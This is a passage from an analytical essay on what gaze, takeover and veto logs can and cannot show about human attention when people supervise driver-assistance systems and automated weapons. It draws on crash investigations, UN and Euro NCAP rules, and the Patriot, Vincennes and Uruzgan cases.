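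This minimum probably would not have required a warning in the last five seconds of either Ford crash. The San Antonio driver's longest look at the screen was 1.6 seconds, and the rule doesn't require the car to add up short looks. A brief glance out of the zone and back must not reset the count, but manufacturers can set the limit for "brief" as low as 0.05 seconds, so a 0.2-second glance at the road could still reset the count in a car that complies. In Philadelphia, the phone seems to have been in the same direction as the windshield, which the rule excludes from the downward zone.

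The NTSB describes the European systems as covering both manual driving and partial automation. However, the Commission's text lets manufacturers design the system to switch off automatically during partial automation if the car has another suitable monitoring system for that mode. Drivers can also turn off the warnings, but the warnings come back on the next time the car starts. In March 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a rule based on the European one, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

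Euro NCAP's voluntary standard is stricter. It adds up short looks and awards points for detecting phones in positions from the driver's knee to the upper part of the steering wheel. But for phones held up in front of the windshield, it leaves out the central part of the driver's view, so it may not test the hardest case, a phone held straight ahead.

Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2025), the person testing for short distractions follows a sequence of looks based on the manufacturer's own detection strategy. A passing score is therefore better evidence that the car does what its maker says than that the strategy catches other dangerous patterns.

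The standard also lets some cars stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one. This is another reason "no warning" in a log may not mean the driver was attentive.

The United States has no equivalent requirement. In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require systems that warn drivers when short looks away from the road add up, and that can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone in the same line of sight. It also asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars.

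### From gaze zones to screen contents

Puscas points out that someone operating a weapon remotely depends on an interface for nearly all contact with the weapon. This makes the job harder, but it helps with recording. Ford's log could show that a driver's gaze was on the windshield, but investigators had to work out from other evidence what was visible through it. A console's computer draws the picture the operator sees, so it can store that picture along with the position of the operator's gaze.

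Suppose a console has four panels: a video image of the target, a map, data on how many civilians may be nearby, and a no-strike list of places such as hospitals that the force must not attack. The system recommends an attack, and two operators each approve it after 20 seconds. The first looks at the image for 16 seconds and the map for four. The second looks at the image for seven seconds, the map for four, the civilian data for six and the no-strike list for three.

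A system that gave a verdict like Ford's and treated the whole screen as the attentive zone would class both operators as attentive. A log of what they looked at would show that the first approved an attack without looking directly at the civilian data or the no-strike list. A commander could ask the operator about that, and a court might find the log more useful than any general attention score.

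Such a log needs regions that move with their contents, such as when the operator drags the map to another screen or the target vehicle drives across the image. It also has to account for windows that cover a region. If a chat window opens over the civilian data and the software uses fixed coordinates, it will record an operator who reads the chat as studying the civilian data. This is the Philadelphia problem again, but it is easier to fix here because the computer tracks which window is in front, although it would not detect a sheet of paper held up to the screen.

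Precision matters more at a console too. The NTSB allowed for an error of up to 4.1 degrees in Ford's gaze estimates, or about 2.6 inches at the distance of the windshield's lower edge. On a screen 28 inches from the operator, the same error would be about two inches. That may be enough to tell whether the operator was looking at a map or a video image, but not which of two neighboring list entries the operator was reading. Desktop trackers can be accurate to about one degree in good conditions, which is half an inch at that distance. A designer could also space the important items farther apart.

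A driver should mostly be looking at the road ahead, but a weapon console usually has no single place where the operator should look. An operator may have good reason to study the image for a long time in one case and the map in another. Storing the gaze positions and the screen contents would therefore make more sense than storing a verdict such as "attentive", which depends on someone's view of where the operator should have looked.

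### Dwell time and scan order

Dwell time is how long a person's gaze stays on one region. Like the time before a click, it is most useful as evidence when it is too short for the person to have read what was there. People read roughly four words a second, so a 40-word entry on a no-strike list takes about ten seconds. The second operator in the example spent three seconds on the list, which is long enough to check a familiar name but not to read a new entry of that length.

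A sufficient dwell time is harder to define, because it depends on what people expect to see. The NTSB cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which half of the road scenes contained a hazard. Younger participants needed about 0.25 seconds of video to identify hazards with 80% accuracy, and older ones needed about 0.45 seconds. When Kosovicheva and colleagues put hazards in only 1% of scenes, participants who saw the scenes briefly missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

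Operators of a weapon system that is nearly always right face conditions like those in the second experiment. A short look at the civilian data might be enough for an operator who has just seen the system make a mistake, but not for one who has approved 200 sound recommendations in a row. So no single dwell time can separate a real check from a token one, and an armed force would have to test any threshold with system errors as rare as they are in service.

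The order in which an operator looks at things can add to this. If the operator looked at the civilian data only after clicking "approve", the data can't have influenced the approval. Looking back and forth between the image and the map several times suggests that the operator was comparing them, perhaps to check that the building in the video was the one marked as the target. The order may also show whether the operator examined the image before reading the system's label for it, though an operator who looks at the image first can still defer to the label.

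The most informative sequences would involve a change on the screen. Suppose a bus enters the picture 12 seconds before an attack. If the operator's gaze moves to the bus, follows it, and then goes to the control that halts the attack, that is fairly strong evidence that the operator noticed the bus and understood that it mattered. If the gaze never comes near the bus, the operator probably missed it. The hardest case to interpret is when the operator looks at the bus but does not act, because the operator may have decided that the bus would be clear in time or may not have recognized it.

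### Testing gaze as evidence of review

Researchers have tracked the eyes of people operating simulated drones and radar consoles, mostly to estimate their workload or to learn which parts of a display they neglect. This work can help a designer choose where to put the no-strike list. Testing whether a gaze record can prove that an operator reviewed a particular attack requires a different experiment.

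Researchers would need cases with a known error. They could ask trained operators to review a long series of recommendations, most of them sound. In a few cases, the civilian data would include a fact that should stop the attack. Some operators would have a reason to check every panel, while others would work under a quota that encouraged them to rush. The researchers could then compare where each operator looked with whether the operator caught the errors.

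Suppose careful operators looked at the civilian data in 90% of cases, and careless ones still did so in 60%, perhaps because the panel was next to the approval button (both figures are invented). A look would be 1.5 times as likely from a careful operator as from a careless one (90 divided by 60). Not looking would be four times as likely from a careless operator as from a careful one (40 divided by 10). If an investigator initially thought the operator was equally likely to be careful or careless, a look would raise the chance that the operator was careful only to 60%, but not looking would raise the chance that the operator was careless to 80%.

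In practice, gaze data would probably be better evidence that an operator skipped a panel than that they reviewed it. It is hard to review a panel without looking at it, but an operator can easily look at one without giving it any thought. Operators could also game a gaze check by sweeping their eyes across every panel, much as drivers game steering torque checks.

### What an eye tracker misses at a console

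An operator may have three or four screens, and one camera will not cover them all well. If the operator turns toward a screen that the camera doesn't cover, the log may contain only "off screen", which could also mean a look at a colleague or out of a window. More cameras would help, but the software would then have to synchronize their readings and place them on a single map of the room.

Operators may learn much of what they know by voice. If an observer reports over the radio that a family has entered the building, the operator can take this in while staring at the wall. In the gaze log, the operator would then appear inattentive at the moment they learned the most important fact about the attack. The first operator in the example may have skipped the no-strike list because a colleague had just read out the relevant entry. Investigators would need the audio, with matching times, before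 concluding that an operator who didn't look at something had failed to check it.

Calibration matches a tracker's readings to known points on the screen. It can drift when an operator leans back or changes seats, and the log may then place the operator's gaze on the neighboring panel with no obvious sign of the error. The console could prompt the operator to look at a few known points at the start of each shift and store the error. Without this check, an operator could reasonably dispute a finding that they had never looked at a small panel.

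Eyewear makes the readings less reliable. Euro NCAP requires systems to work with clear glasses and medical-style face masks. If the driver wears very dark sunglasses, the car need only alert the driver within ten seconds that monitoring has stopped working. The basic test in the European Commission's rules uses a driver with no glasses, hat, mask or beard, unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise. Soldiers may wear helmets, protective goggles or gas masks, so a force would have to test a tracker with the equipment its soldiers wear. The log should record "eyes not visible" as a separate state, so that nobody later mistakes a camera failure for an operator's lapse.

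Stress and fatigue change how people look at things, and sometimes make the record seem better. A frightened operator may stare at the apparent threat and neglect the rest of the screen, which would produce a long dwell time on the target. An exhausted one may keep looking at the right panel without taking much in. Euro NCAP's standard treats an eye closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of three seconds or more as sleep. A console could detect these in the same way, but an operator can be too tired to judge an attack well long before their eyes close.

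Despite these limitations, eye tracking could fill a gap for operators who supervise with a veto by showing whether they were following an attack they let proceed. For a weapon activated hours in advance, any useful gaze record would have to come from the console where the operator set its limits.

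## Takeovers, vetoes and the time available for them

A takeover or a veto is stronger evidence than a look at a screen, because the person has changed what the machine does next. But a log usually stores only which control someone used and when, and both details can mislead. After a fatal crash in Texas in 2026, investigators counted pressure on the accelerator as an override, though the driver may not have meant to take control. If a person does nothing, the log may not show whether they had time to act.

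### What a takeover log contains

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies such a log in detail. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which do all of the driving at up to 130 km/h (81 mph) on roads with a barrier between opposing lanes and no pedestrians or cyclists. These are Level 3 systems, and every car that has one must store a list of events, including these:

| Entry | What the log must distinguish |
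|---|---|
| Activation | Nothing further |
| Takeover request | A planned event, such as a motorway exit; an unplanned one, such as roadworks; an unavailable, absent or unbuckled driver; a system failure; the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or turn signal |
| Deactivation | The off switch; steering; braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel |
| Driver input reduced or suppressed | Nothing further |
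| Emergency maneuver | Its start and end |
| Automatic stop after an unanswered request | Nothing further |
| Collision | Nothing further |

Each entry needs a date, a time in whole seconds and a way to identify the software version. If a log shows a request at 14:05:10 and a steering override at 14:05:16, the driver took between five and seven seconds to respond, because the log leaves out fractions of a second. The clock may also be wrong by up to a second. This error matters most when investigators compare the log with another record, such as a phone's, because it shifts both of the car's entries by about the same amount and so barely changes the interval between them.

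The regulation doesn't require the car to record everything it checks when a driver takes over. After a request to take over, a driver can end the automation by holding the wheel, without steering or braking, but only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking mainly at the road ahead. The car doesn't have to record which test of attention the driver passed, and the regulation's list of reasons for deactivation has no separate code for this kind of takeover. Manufacturers can store more than the minimum.

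The log can also record a lapse late. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, have each shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver could take over. When it does, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. A driver could therefore be asleep for 45 seconds before the slowest compliant car logs "driver unavailability".

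Broader UN rules for automated driving also require cars to store safety data, as UN News (2026) reported in June. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are approved under the broader rules.

### How long a driver has to respond

Under Regulation 157, a takeover request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins to stop itself, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately. For a planned event, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody takes over.

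Ten seconds is a design rule, not a measurement of how long drivers need. Drivers in Horrey and Wickens's simulator experiment took an average of two seconds or less to respond to a hazard. A driver who has spent 20 minutes watching a film would probably need longer, because they would also have to find the wheel and work out what the traffic around them was doing.

A fast takeover can still be a poor one. Suppose two drivers get a request to take over because a truck has broken down in their lane. The first swerves into the next lane after two seconds, without seeing the motorcycle there. The second takes six seconds, checks the mirror and brakes smoothly. The log would show a steering override after two seconds and a braking override after six, which would make the first driver look more alert. To judge the quality of a takeover, investigators need to know what happened next, such as how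 hard the car braked and how close it came to other vehicles.

Speed is a poor measure of vetoes for the same reason. An operator who vetoes every attack within a second of the alert would have an excellent response time but might let a real missile through.

What happens when the human does nothing also varies. A Level 3 car stops if the driver ignores a request to take over, and a weapon that needs approval for each attack holds fire. A car with partial automation keeps driving, and a weapon whose operator has a veto goes ahead with the attack. Holding fire is not as safe a default in missile defense as stopping usually is for a car.

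### Automation that switches off just before impact

In the 16 crashes with emergency and road maintenance vehicles that NHTSA reviewed in 2022, Autopilot switched off on average less than one second before impact. A log that stored only the system's state at impact could therefore show Autopilot as off and mislead a reader into thinking the driver was in control. Most people can't notice a hazard and respond in less than a second, so the driver had no practical control. The late switch-off doesn't prove that Tesla wanted to hide anything, since a system may switch off because it detects a situation it can't handle.

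Regulation 157 deals with this fairly well. After a crash, investigators must be able to retrieve at least the last 30 seconds of entries before the event data recorder was triggered. If there were no entries in that period, they must be able to find the last activation or deactivation since the car was switched on. When two entries have the same timestamp, the log must show which came first. Investigators could then tell that the system switched off before the collision, but not whether it did so 0.2 or 0.8 seconds before.

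A weapon could create the same false impression by passing a difficult target to its operator two seconds before the last chance to abort. The record would list a person as in control during the attack, even though the machine had already made the decision. The record should therefore include when the operator received control and how much time was left to abort.

### The Texas crash

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had Full Self-Driving engaged at the time of the crash but "manually overrode" it beforehand by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

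These findings are consistent because Regulation 157 defines an override as a driver's input that takes priority over the system while the system is still active. In a Tesla, pressing the accelerator changes the speed while the software keeps steering, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*. The car can therefore be under two kinds of control at once, and a single entry such as "engaged" or "overridden" records only one of them.

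The car's data shows that Full Self-Driving had signaled left and begun to turn when the driver pressed the accelerator, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*, which draws on court records. The steering wheel then started turning right and the car headed toward the house. The article doesn't make clear whether the driver or the software turned the wheel. FOX 26 Houston reports that the accelerator reached 100% within six seconds, but Electrek reports that the driver held it to the floor for about six seconds.

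Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on July 1. They argue that he overrode the system's speed on purpose, and cite searches on his phone such as "Tesla fsd too timid". According to TechSpot, he told officials he had "passed out" while changing the music on the touchscreen. Electrek thinks he panicked and pressed the wrong pedal.

The pedal reading fits all three explanations, so investigators needed other evidence to choose between them. They found no stuck pedal, seizure, stroke, heart attack, alcohol or drugs, which weakens the driver's account but doesn't rule out a simple faint. He had pressed the accelerator several times earlier in the neighborhood, and he did not brake in the final minute. The earlier presses and the searches suggest that he was used to speeding the car up while the software was driving. They don't explain as well why he would have kept his foot down as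 the car headed for a house.

*Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, treats the override as a sign that the software was not to blame. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its findings on July 15. A full press of the accelerator is good evidence of why the car sped up, but a driver can press the pedal and cause a crash without having decided to take over.

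Regulation 157 would have separated the two more clearly, although it doesn't apply to Tesla's Level 2 system. Under it, pressing the accelerator beyond a threshold triggers a takeover request, and the automation turns off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. The system may also reduce or suppress the input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The log has a separate entry for each of these events.

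Operators can also override one of a weapon's functions and leave the rest automated. Suppose an operator moves a target to the front of the queue, and the weapon attacks it a minute earlier than planned. An entry of "manual override" would be accurate, but it would not show that the system chose and identified the target. A useful log would record separately whether a person or the system selected the target, which of them set the time of the attack, and who could still stop it.

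### Working out a time budget

To interpret a missing takeover or veto, an investigator needs to know how much time the person had. For a veto, the time runs from the alert to the last moment when a command can still stop the attack. The delay before the alert appears on the screen uses up some of it, and so does the delay in sending a command to the weapon. The operator then has to understand the situation and decide what to do:

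*time left over = time from alert to last possible abort − display delay − transmission delay − time to understand − time to decide*

If the answer is negative, the operator had a veto button but no real chance to use it.

The time available to take over differed widely between the two Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated in 2024. Neither driver got an alert about the stopped car, so the time starts when the car became visible, which was about 12 seconds before impact in San Antonio and at most five seconds before impact in Philadelphia. If hard braking slows a car by 7 meters per second every second, the San Antonio driver had to start braking about 2.4 seconds before impact to stop in time, and the Philadelphia driver about 2.3 seconds before. That left about 9.6 seconds to notice the stopped car and start braking in San Antonio, and at most 2.7 seconds in Philadelphia.

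The table subtracts two seconds from each for noticing the hazard and responding, a figure based on the slower group in the simulator experiment. The air defense column is an invented example, and all its numbers are assumptions.

| Seconds | San Antonio | Philadelphia | Air defense (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first sight or alert to last useful action | 9.6 | 2.7 | 60 |
| Display delay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
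| Transmission delay | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Understanding and deciding | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| Left over | 7.6 | 0.7 | 32 |

The San Antonio driver had more than seven seconds to spare, so his failure to brake is strong evidence that he wasn't watching the road. The Philadelphia driver had at most 0.7 seconds, and less if another car blocked her view. Even an attentive driver in her position might have hit the stopped car, though probably at a lower speed.

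With one target, the air defense operator has 32 seconds left over, enough for a 20-second radio call to ask whether any friendly aircraft are nearby. If two targets appear together, understanding and deciding take 50 seconds, which leaves only seven, too few for the call. With three targets, the operator needs 78 seconds and has 60. A log that covered each target separately would not show that the operator ran short of time because several targets appeared at once.

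A weapon should therefore store the last possible abort time for each attack, along with any other alerts the operator had to attend to at the time. Investigators might not be able to reconstruct the abort time later, because it depends on the range, the target's speed and the state of the data link. A veto that came too late would also be worth keeping, since it shows that the operator disagreed with an attack that went ahead.

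### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three people. The system had misclassified both friendly aircraft as incoming missiles. In a third incident, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system.

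The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board found that a series of human and machine failures combined to cause the deaths. The board judged that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, so Patriot would fire without waiting for a person. It noted that operators had "very limited" time to decide about ballistic missiles. Training relied on "rote drills" more than on judgment, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. They learned to react quickly and not to question the system's output.

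In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified target, so automatic firing doesn't fully explain the deaths. A log of such an attack could accurately record the radar track, the system's classification, the mode and the operator's confirmation, and still look just like the log of a correct attack on a missile. Investigators would also need to know what else was on the display, what the crew had learned to do with that information and how long they had before the supposed missile arrived.

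The incidents seem to have changed less than one might expect. Bode and Watts (2021) write in *Meaning-less Human Control* that experts recognize the problems with the operator's role in air defense, and that this has led to some tactical changes in how forces use the systems, but not to a more fundamental reassessment of whether to keep adding automation.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job at sea, and Kahn and colleagues compare the two to find out how an organization affects how people use automation. The two systems offer almost the same choices. Operators can identify each radar track themselves or let the system do it. Each system can also pick out the threats and let a person decide whether to fire, or fire by itself at anything that meets preset criteria. In that automatic mode, a person can still halt the attack.

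The difference is in how the two services ran them. The Army preferred automatic mode, while the Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, even when Aegis could do so alone. Navy training material also warned that equipment might fail, including the system that sends an aircraft an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer with a code.

The same entry could mean different things in the two services. "Semi-automatic, operator confirmed" might follow a discussion among several people on a ship, or a practiced reflex in a Patriot unit. A reader with only the console log could not tell which, so training records and standing orders should be part of the evidence.

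The Navy's approach had limits too, especially when time was short. Under the 1991 manual, sailors had to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that didn't reply. If there was no time for that, they had to assume it was an enemy, so the Navy, which wanted people to decide, had already made the decision for them. Its preference for human decisions also didn't stop the cruiser *Vincennes* from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Comparing so few accidents from different wars can't establish which approach is safer, but it does give good reason to doubt that a console's mode setting shows how much a person contributed.

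Bode and Watts cataloged 28 air defense systems, studied failures involving four of them, and argue that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision. They call the resulting roles "minimal but impossibly complex". The machine does the routine work, and the person has to spot its rare mistakes, often in seconds and without having followed how it produced its output.

Their evidence supports the claim that this can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because they chose cases in which something had gone badly wrong. Attacks that a supervisor rightly stopped or rightly allowed are missing from their detailed analysis. They support a new treaty on autonomous weapons and produced the report with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group. Still, their account of passive supervision fits the findings of the Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot without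 seeking such a treaty.

Under one proposal, meaningful human control of a particular attack requires three conditions besides the ability to abort it. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinize the machine's decision instead of trusting it too much. A time budget is a useful test of the last condition because an operator with no spare time could hardly have scrutinized the decision, though having spare time doesn't prove that they did.

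### Reading a log with no vetoes

A log can look the same whether the operator agreed with the system, was looking at a phone, or was still reading the civilian data when the last chance to abort passed. A time budget could identify the operator who ran out of time, and an eye tracker might identify the one looking at a phone. Neither would prove that an operator who agreed had good reasons.

A longer record is only of limited help in judging whether a supervisor was paying attention. Suppose a system wrongly proposes an attack once in every 500 cases, at random. In a run of 200 attacks, there is a 67% chance that it makes no mistakes, so a perfect supervisor would usually have nothing to veto and would have the same record as one who slept through all 200. Over 2,000 attacks, the chance of no mistakes falls to about 2%, and an absence of vetoes starts to look suspicious. Even then, a commander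 would need independent evidence of the error rate, because the system might be better than expected.

The commander would also learn of the pattern too late, after some of the mistakes had already killed people. A pattern over 2,000 attacks would not show what the operator was thinking during any one of them.

### Authorizing attacks in advance

When an operator has only a second or two, a better alert or a larger abort button won't give them a real decision. Commanders could instead exercise judgment earlier, as the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis allow. An officer who sets the criteria for these modes may have hours to consult intelligence staff, look up civilian air routes and test the settings against recorded traffic. This fits the American position that people can implement their judgment through automation.

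It may also produce better evidence than a veto log, because a supervisor with three seconds to decide has no time to record reasons. The officer can write down why the limits are reasonable before anyone knows how the attack will turn out, which makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards.

The main objection is that the officer approves a description without seeing the actual target. In 2003, friendly aircraft matched Patriot's criteria for a missile, and a crew that had approved attacks on missiles in advance would not have approved attacks on those aircraft. Bode and Watts consider human involvement at the time of the attack the decisive part of meaningful control, and would not accept earlier decisions as a substitute. They also worry that practices which seem acceptable in air defense will lower the standard for other weapons, whose operators could have had more time.

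The strength of the objection depends on what else could meet the criteria. Very little resembles a fast, low missile heading straight for a warship in an empty sea, and the crew could die while the system waits for a person to decide. Near a busy flight path, the same settings could match a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Advance authorization is much easier to defend for the warship, especially if it expires soon or when a friendly aircraft enters the area.

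A force that relies on advance authorization should record who set the limits, what they knew and when the authorization ended. It should not count a supervisor's silence as a second approval if the supervisor had no time to object.

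## How people can watch closely and still judge badly

Someone can look straight at a hazard, notice it and still do nothing because they expect the machine to deal with it. On a Swedish test track, 21 of 76 drivers supervising an automated car hit an obstacle they were looking at. Military crews have also misread targets they were following closely, including an Iranian airliner in 1988 and an Afghan convoy in 2010. Investigators used recordings of both attacks to help establish what the crews got wrong, but the recordings didn't fully show why.

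### Looking, noticing, understanding and judging

Suppose a man carrying a long object appears on a roof in an operator's video feed. The operator looks at him if their eyes point at that part of the screen, and notices him if they register that a man is there holding something. They understand the scene if they work out that the object is a camera tripod, and they use judgment when they decide whether the attack should still go ahead.

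An eye tracker can measure looking, but not understanding or judgment. An operator who notices the man on the roof sometimes changes posture or follows him with their gaze, but can also notice him without any visible reaction. Speech can reveal more. An operator who says "he has a rifle" has noticed the man but mistaken his tripod for a weapon. One who says nothing may have made the same mistake, identified the tripod, or missed the man altogether.

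### An obstacle in plain view

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Most of the researchers worked at Volvo at the time. In two of the experiments, 76 people supervised a supposedly automated car that followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). A safety driver hidden in the back seat actually drove it. The researchers told participants that the system had limits, such as in handling objects in the lane, and that they had to step in when needed. Participants who looked away too long or too often got reminders.

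After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed either an inflatable car or a garbage bag, about three seconds away. The drivers had already glimpsed it from the top of a rise, 11 seconds before they would reach it. Their own car did not brake or warn them, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object.

The reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found that all but one of the 76 drivers looked ahead throughout the last two seconds. A gaze log of those two seconds would therefore have been almost useless for distinguishing the drivers who crashed from those who avoided a crash.

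Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected the car to do and what it did. In their view, being engaged depends mainly on understanding that one has to act. When questioned, 95% of the drivers who had crashed said they had expected the automation to respond, contrary to the instructions they had received.

Drivers hit the car and the garbage bag at almost the same rate. Of the 30 drivers who met the car, 8 hit it (27%), and of the 46 who met the bag, 13 hit it (28%). This makes it less likely that some drivers hit the bag because they decided it wasn't worth swerving for.

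Having to hold the wheel made no clear difference either. Of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on it, nine crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to (26%). These groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the drivers who had to hold the wheel didn't steer any earlier. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel.

### What the test-track drivers did before the crash

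No one seems to have independently replicated the experiment. Pipkorn and colleagues reanalyzed the same 76 drivers, using video to time when each one first looked surprised and when they steered. They compared drivers who said they had trusted the automation to handle the obstacle with drivers who said they hadn't.

Low-trust and high-trust drivers both typically showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. The low-trust drivers steered 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before. This suggests that the two groups noticed something at about the same time but differed in when they realized they had to act. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group. However, drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an object may be more inclined to say they had been relying on the car.

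About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the previous 30 minutes, according to an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues that Pipkorn's team cites. A longer gaze record might have identified many of them, but we can't judge how reliable it would be without knowing how many drivers looked away as often and still avoided the object. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on a few seconds of gaze data, like the data used to class Ford's drivers as attentive, but weaker evidence against eye tracking in general.

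Other studies partly support the finding. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that drivers supervising partial automation in a simulator responded to hazards later than people driving manually. But an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues found that making inattentive drivers hold the wheel helped when the car drifted out of its lane. Holding the wheel may help more with a steering fault than with an obstacle the driver expects the car to avoid.

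The participants knew they were in a study and met no other traffic, so the 28% figure shouldn't be taken as a crash rate for real roads. But the mistake could easily occur at a weapon console. An operator who believes the system screens out hospitals might see an ambulance outside a building and assume the system has already accounted for it.

### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

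The ship kept an unusually full record for its time. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the computers for its radar, command decisions and weapons stored their signals on magnetic tape, which let investigators verify when each action happened. The tapes show that the airliner took off at 10:17 a.m. and climbed steadily while its transponder sent a code of a kind civilian aircraft use.

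This record overturned the first official account. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that the aircraft was diving, traveling at more than 500 mph and outside the normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation and found that the plane was climbing, inside the corridor and flying at 400 to 475 mph. A memo in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that the defense secretary approved the findings on August 19. Without the tapes, investigators would have relied much more on the memories of a crew that believed it had been under attack.

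The tapes proved that the airliner had not descended, but they are less useful for explaining why crew members reported that it had. A mix-up over track numbers, the labels that the ship's Aegis system gave to radar contacts, may be part of the reason. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain, Will Rogers, asked for an update on track 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of track 4474, but by then the computer had given that number to a US Navy jet and was tracking the airliner as 4131.

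If the console had tracked eye movements, it could have shown an operator giving full attention to an altitude that was accurate but belonged to the wrong aircraft. To catch this error, a log would have to store which aircraft each number referred to when the operator read it.

The case has also become an example in the debate over trust in machines. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's history suggests that at least one error came from relying on a number that Aegis had reassigned. Both could be true of different moments. The tapes can't show how much each mattered, because they recorded what the computers received and processed, not what each sailor saw or believed.

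They also show little about Rogers's own judgment. Crowe later told reporters that Rogers thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, and that he never got it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. A captain can weigh reports carefully and still make a terrible decision if the reports are false.

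David Carlson, the captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, saw that the contact was climbing and was not sending the signals he would expect from an F-14. He correctly concluded that it was an airliner but didn't pass this on, because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information. His correct judgment therefore had no effect on the attack, and the tapes on the *Vincennes* would not include it.

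### The Uruzgan strike

On February 21, 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The attack killed up to 23 civilians and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The crew of a Predator drone had watched the convoy for hours and told a Special Forces commander on the ground that it was a force preparing to attack American and Afghan troops.

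Investigators had the drone's video, the radio traffic and long interviews with the people involved. The geographer Derek Gregory uses them to reconstruct the night minute by minute in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. Shortly after 5:30 a.m., a gunship also following the convoy ran low on fuel. The controller responsible for directing air strikes stressed that "we really need PID" (positive identification) before anyone could fire. The Predator's pilot told the crew "so it's us" when the gunship left.

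By then, the people watching the convoy had a reason to look for evidence that it was hostile, because they needed that evidence to attack. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting the convoy was not hostile. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes this finding and reports that McHale called the crew's reports "inaccurate and unprofessional". He also blamed command posts that should have analyzed the reports and given the ground commander better advice.

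The recordings could prove that contrary information had reached the crew and that their reports gave it too little weight, but not what each person was thinking. If a crew member described a figure as an adult man, for example, a transcript would not show whether they saw a man or chose the description that fitted what everyone expected. Investigators also watch such video knowing who was in the vehicles, which makes the signs look more obvious than they may have been at the time.

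The drone crew watched for hours and evidently didn't correct its mistake. The Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reported that the helicopter crews stopped firing after the first salvo because they saw brightly colored clothing, a strong sign that women were present. The helicopter crews may have had a clearer view by then. Still, a measure of attention would probably have scored the drone crew much higher than the helicopter crews, even though the helicopter crews recognized the problem.

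A similar failure occurred in Kabul on August 29, 2021, when an American strike hit a vehicle that posed no threat. The official fact sheet, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021), attributes the failure partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits existing beliefs. The investigation found no violation of the law of war, so a record of a lawful process may still describe a bad judgment. Holder (2022) uses the Uruzgan strike in *Compliance Trap* to argue that a focus on legal compliance is detached from how armed forces achieve compliance in practice.

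### Experiments with unreliable advice

Uruzgan is mainly a case of people misleading one another. In the Patriot shootdowns, crews accepted a machine's mistake, and several experiments have tried to measure how readily people accept such mistakes.

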